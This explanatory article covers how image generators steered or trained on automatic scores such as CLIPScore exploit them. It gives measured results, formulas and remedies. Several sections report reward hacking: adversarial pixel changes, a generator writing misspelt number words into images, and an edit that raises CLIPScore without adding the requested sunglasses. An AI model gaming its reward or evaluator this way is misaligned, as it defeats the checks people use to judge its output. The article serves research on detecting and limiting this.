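The table shows what random search did on 200 prompts with different scores in charge. The aesthetic score predicts how people would rate an image's looks and ignores the prompt. The last column is a grade from 0 to 100 by Gemini 1.5 Flash, which covers accuracy, visual quality and three other aspects:

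| Images chosen by | CLIPScore | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No selection | 0.71 | 5.79 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| CLIPScore | 0.82 | 5.68 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| Aesthetic score | 0.69 | 6.38 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| ImageReward | 0.74 | 5.81 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 0.77 | 6.06 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Each score favours the images it was used to select. The images selected with CLIPScore rank first of the four selections by CLIPScore, but third by Gemini. Ma and colleagues call this over-fitting "verifier hacking", where the verifier is the model that scores the candidates. In separate tests on ImageNet classes, selecting with CLIP also made the images less varied, because a verifier that scores images one at a time can't reward variety.

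The harm was mild here. All four selections got a higher grade than unselected images, and choosing by CLIPScore lowered the aesthetic score by only 2%. Ma and colleagues point out that search doesn't change the generator, so every image is one it could have produced anyway.

A more efficient search can raise the score further. Riise and colleagues used Infinity, a generator that builds an image in 13 stages from coarse to fine, so a program can try several continuations at each stage and keep the best. With 390 images per prompt, this raised CLIPScore to 0.85, compared with 0.80 for picking from 390 independent images. ImageReward was 1.08 and 1.09 respectively, so by that measure the additional 0.05 brought no improvement. Keeping several partial images at each stage raised CLIPScore to 0.86 and ImageReward to 1.16.

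### CLIP guidance

The methods described so far only compare scores. CLIP guidance also uses the score's gradient, which measures how fast the score would change if any one pixel value increased.

At each step, a diffusion model predicts a slightly less noisy version of the current image. The prediction consists of a mean μ and a variance Σ for every pixel value, and the program draws the next image at random from this range. In CLIP guidance, it first shifts the mean:

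shifted mean = μ + s × Σ × gradient of [f(x) · g(c)]

Here *x* is the current noisy image, *c* is the prompt, and *f* and *g* are CLIP's image and text encoders, so f(x) · g(c) is the dot product of the two embeddings. The guidance scale *s* sets how far the gradient shifts the mean. Suppose a pixel value has a mean of 0.40, a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 3. With *s* = 2, the shifted mean is 0.40 + 2 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.46. With a gradient of −3, it would be 0.34. The program does this for every pixel value, samples the next image and computes a new gradient for it.

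Steering a generator by the score should work because, for a fixed prompt, a well-trained CLIP ranks images by p(text | image). The score's gradient therefore points towards images that people would be more likely to caption with the prompt.

For most of the process, however, the image is full of noise, and ordinary CLIP was trained on clean pictures. Its embedding of a noisy image may mean little, so the gradient may push the image in a useless direction. Nichol and colleagues therefore trained a separate CLIP on noisy images, with the usual loss, and gave its image encoder the noise level as an additional input. Others had guided diffusion models with the public CLIP, but they needed extra tricks, such as scoring altered copies of the image, and the specially trained CLIP compared favourably without them. Another solution is to score the generator's estimate of the clean image, as Ma and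 colleagues did when they searched among partly finished images.

Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance, which needs no second model. They replaced 20% of the captions in a further round of training with empty text, so that their generator could predict the noise in an image with or without a prompt. During generation, the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

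prediction used = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

In classifier-free guidance, if the predictions for one value are 0.4 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a scale of 3 gives 0.4 + 3 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.7. The method relies on the ratio p(image | text) / p(image), which by Bayes' rule equals p(text | image) / p(text), the ratio that CLIP estimates. With perfect models, classifier-free guidance and CLIP guidance would push the image in the same direction. In practice, the results depend on how well each model estimates the ratio.

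At a given level of realism, as measured by FID, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. People disagreed with that ranking. The table gives their verdicts as Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, with each method at the strength that people had liked best:

| Method | Match with caption | Photorealism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier-free guidance | 111 | 83 |
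| CLIP guidance | 29 | −73 |
| No guidance | −106 | −89 |

By these ratings, images made with CLIP guidance would beat unguided ones on caption match about 69% of the time. But they would lose to images made with classifier-free guidance 62% of the time on caption match and 71% of the time on photorealism.

Nichol and colleagues suspect that CLIP guidance produces adversarial examples, which are inputs tuned to fool a network. The human judgments fit this explanation, but they show only that the score overrated the images, not why. A larger CLIP, trained separately on noisy images, guided the generator, and the public ViT-B/16 CLIP graded the results. Whatever inflated the score therefore carried over from one CLIP to the other, so grading with a different backbone is not enough to prevent the problem.

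### Why gradients mislead

An input image for ViT-B/32 has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. Nobody would notice if each value changed by one brightness level out of 255. But if each change raised the cosine by just one millionth, the total rise would be 0.15, enough to turn a poor match into a good one. When Zhang and Wan made every pixel value one level brighter, the cosine moved by only 0.007 on average, presumably because most of the small effects cancelled out. The gradient shows which values to raise and which to lower so that the effects add up.

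*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the score. The result looked almost identical to the original image but had a much higher CLIPScore.

Limiting the search to images that a generator can produce doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues also used BigGAN, a generator that turns a list of numbers into an image in one pass. They started from an image of a dog and adjusted its list to raise the score for the text "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture still showed the dog, with slightly different colours.

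Their remedy, AugCLIP, averages the score over many randomly altered copies of the image:

AugCLIP(text, image) = average of cos(text, altered copy)

The program shifts, resizes or recolours each copy, or blanks out part of it. A pattern of tiny changes that inflates the original image's CLIP score will usually fail to do so on most of the copies, whereas a cat is still recognisable after any of these alterations. With AugCLIP as the target, the dog soon turned into a white cat.

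Raising AugCLIP also raised the ordinary score by a similar amount, but raising the ordinary score did not raise AugCLIP as much. This suggests a check that takes little computation: if an image has been optimised for CLIPScore and its ordinary score has risen much more than the average over altered copies, the gain is probably not real. Averaging protects only against tricks that stop working when the image is altered. Writing the word "cat" in large letters would raise the score on most of the copies too.

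The problem persists in current work. *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, October 2026), a paper on editing images to raise a chosen score, gives an example in which the request was to add sunglasses. Optimising CLIPScore raised it from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. Another version of the edit added visible sunglasses but scored only 0.271. Taken at face value, with a scaling factor of 100, the gap of 0.085 would mean that the request fits the image without sunglasses about 5,000 times better than the image with them.

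The successful version added a term that doesn't use CLIP. This term compares the generator's predictions for a description of the desired image and a description of the original, and moves the image in the direction of the difference. This is close to classifier-free guidance, with the description of the original in place of the empty text.

One example can't show how often this happens, and the averages over 300 face edits are mixed. When Zhou and colleagues optimised CLIPScore, their method scored 0.354 on it, compared with 0.265 for the next best of seven methods. It also had the best ImageReward score, but came second to last on HPSv2, a model that predicts human preferences. At least part of its large lead in CLIPScore therefore probably doesn't reflect better images.

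### Training with the score as a reward

Training changes the generator, so a kind of image that was once extremely rare can become its normal output. Training therefore lacks the safeguard of best-of-N selection, which can only choose among N images from the unchanged generator.

If the program can compute the score's gradient, it can pass it back through the generator and adjust the parameters directly. Reinforcement learning needs only the score. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called DDPO. It treats every denoising step as a decision and the score of the finished image as the reward for all of them. The program generates a batch of images and changes the parameters in the direction

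average of [reward × sum over steps of the gradient of log p(step)]

Steps that led to high-scoring images thus become more likely than steps that led to low-scoring ones. The program then generates new images with the changed model and repeats the process.

Avoiding the score's gradient doesn't prevent reward hacking. To reward prompt-image alignment, Black and colleagues had the vision-language model LLaVA describe each image and measured the similarity between the description and the prompt, instead of using CLIPScore. In a related experiment with prompts that specified a number of animals, the generator learned to write misspelt number words into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. LLaVA, like CLIP, is easily misled by writing in an image.

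Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, report what happens when CLIPScore is the only reward. The table shows changes relative to the original generator. HPS and HP are models that predict human preferences, and ICT is the group's own measure of how much of the prompt an image shows:

| Training steps | CLIPScore | ICT | HPS | HP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
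| 100 | +0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 200 | +3.40% | +0.26% | −0.08% | −0.05% |
| 300 | +6.56% | +4.45% | −2.58% | −1.00% |
| 400 | +7.27% | +6.16% | −2.78% | −4.38% |

Scores from the preference models barely fell during the first half of the rise in CLIPScore. Over the last hundred steps, CLIPScore gained only 0.7 percentage points while HP lost 3.4. ICT kept rising, so the images may have matched their prompts better while looking worse. But ICT comes from the same group's work with capped CLIP scores, so it is not independent evidence.

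Other rewards have their own side effects. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the generator Janus-Pro with three kinds of reward. They didn't test plain CLIPScore, but one reward was HPS, a CLIP model further trained on human preferences. Training with HPS led to garish, oversaturated colours. Rewards from an object detector or a vision-language model led to simple scenes with the object in the centre. All three kinds led to visible faults such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

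The rewards still helped when the generator was initially weak. On a test graded by GPT-4o, training with HPS raised the realism score of the small version of Janus-Pro from 0.36 to 0.45, but lowered the larger version's score from 0.55 to 0.47. A plausible explanation is that a crude reward can correct crude mistakes, but helps little when a generator already makes few of them.

### How well the remedies work

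One remedy is to penalise the generator for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the ideal result of an edit shows how this works. Leaving out their term for preserving the original picture, it is:

new probability of an image ∝ original probability × *e*^(β × score)

A smaller β means a tighter limit. Suppose CLIP mistakenly gives an image a cosine 0.10 higher than that of an image that really matches the text. Its probability relative to the matching image rises by a factor of about 7 with β = 20, and about 22,000 with β = 100. A tight limit therefore keeps such images rare, but it holds back real improvements just as much, because the formula can't distinguish them from scoring errors. DDPO's own safeguard is weaker because it limits only how far each update can go, and many small updates can still add up to a large drift.

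Mixing rewards helps if they have different weaknesses. In Ma and colleagues' search, using the average rank on three scores produced the images that Gemini graded highest. But adding a reward can also make the results worse. On prompts that test colours, shapes, counts and positions, ImageReward alone beat the mixture in all six categories, because the mixture included the aesthetic score, which is computed without the prompt.

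Mixing rewards can't fix a fault that none of them detects. When Hong and colleagues combined HPS with the object detector, training became more stable but the faulty limbs and rackets remained. They then tested existing rewards on 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with such a fault. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than guessing, and ImageReward, the best of the existing rewards, did so in 68%.

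They added a reward for this specific fault. A vision-language model answers a question about visible faults in each image, and they refined the question's wording using about 200 labelled images. The resulting reward was 80% accurate on the pairs. Adding it to HPS and the object detector raised the realism of the small Janus-Pro from 0.48 to 0.58. The reward is still imperfect, though, and longer training could presumably exploit it as well.

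Early stopping is simple and can work well. In the training run with CLIPScore as the only reward, stopping after 200 steps would have kept almost half of the gain with practically no loss on the preference models. But it is hard to know when to stop, because CLIPScore was still rising at step 400. A second measure is needed to detect when the damage begins, and it may detect it late.

Ba and colleagues object that early stopping doesn't remove the cause. They blame training towards one target for all prompts, when the highest score a good image can reach differs from prompt to prompt. The target can't literally be the cause, because it is a constant in their formula and has no effect on the gradient. But their underlying point is sound. Once an image is as good as its prompt allows, only errors can raise its score further, and ordinary training continues to optimise for a higher score.

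Before training, one method generates sample images for each prompt and picks out those that no other sample beats on all the rewards together. Training then moves weaker images towards the scores of these samples, since the generator is known to be able to reach them. If an unreliable reward such as CLIPScore starts to make the images worse, a program based on GPT-4o removes that reward and restores an earlier version of the generator. People preferred the resulting images in nearly 80% of comparisons. However, only 17% of the images improved on all four rewards at once, so a gain on one score often came with a loss on another.

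### Why the steering score can't be the test

Suppose a score is the sum of an image's true fit to its prompt and an unrelated error, both normally distributed with the same spread. If a program picks the highest-scoring of N images, on average half of the gain in score will be error, so reporting that gain as the improvement in fit will overstate it by a factor of two. The overstatement can be much larger when the generator is guided by the score's gradients or trained on the score, because these methods can produce errors far larger than any that occur by chance.

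CLIPScore can still be used to check images from a generator steered by a different measure. When Zhou and colleagues optimised ImageReward too strongly, it levelled off while CLIPScore, HPSv2 and the aesthetic score all fell, which exposed the over-optimisation. This evidence comes from only three images, but it is sensible to check results with measures other than the one being optimised, as the paper does throughout.

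Those checks need to differ as much as possible from the target. HPSv2 and the aesthetic score both build on CLIP, so they may share some of its errors. A measure also stops being independent once it has influenced the result. If developers train a generator on CLIPScore and stop when HPSv2 begins to fall, they have used both scores to choose the final version. They then need human ratings or a different kind of metric to show that this version is better than the original.
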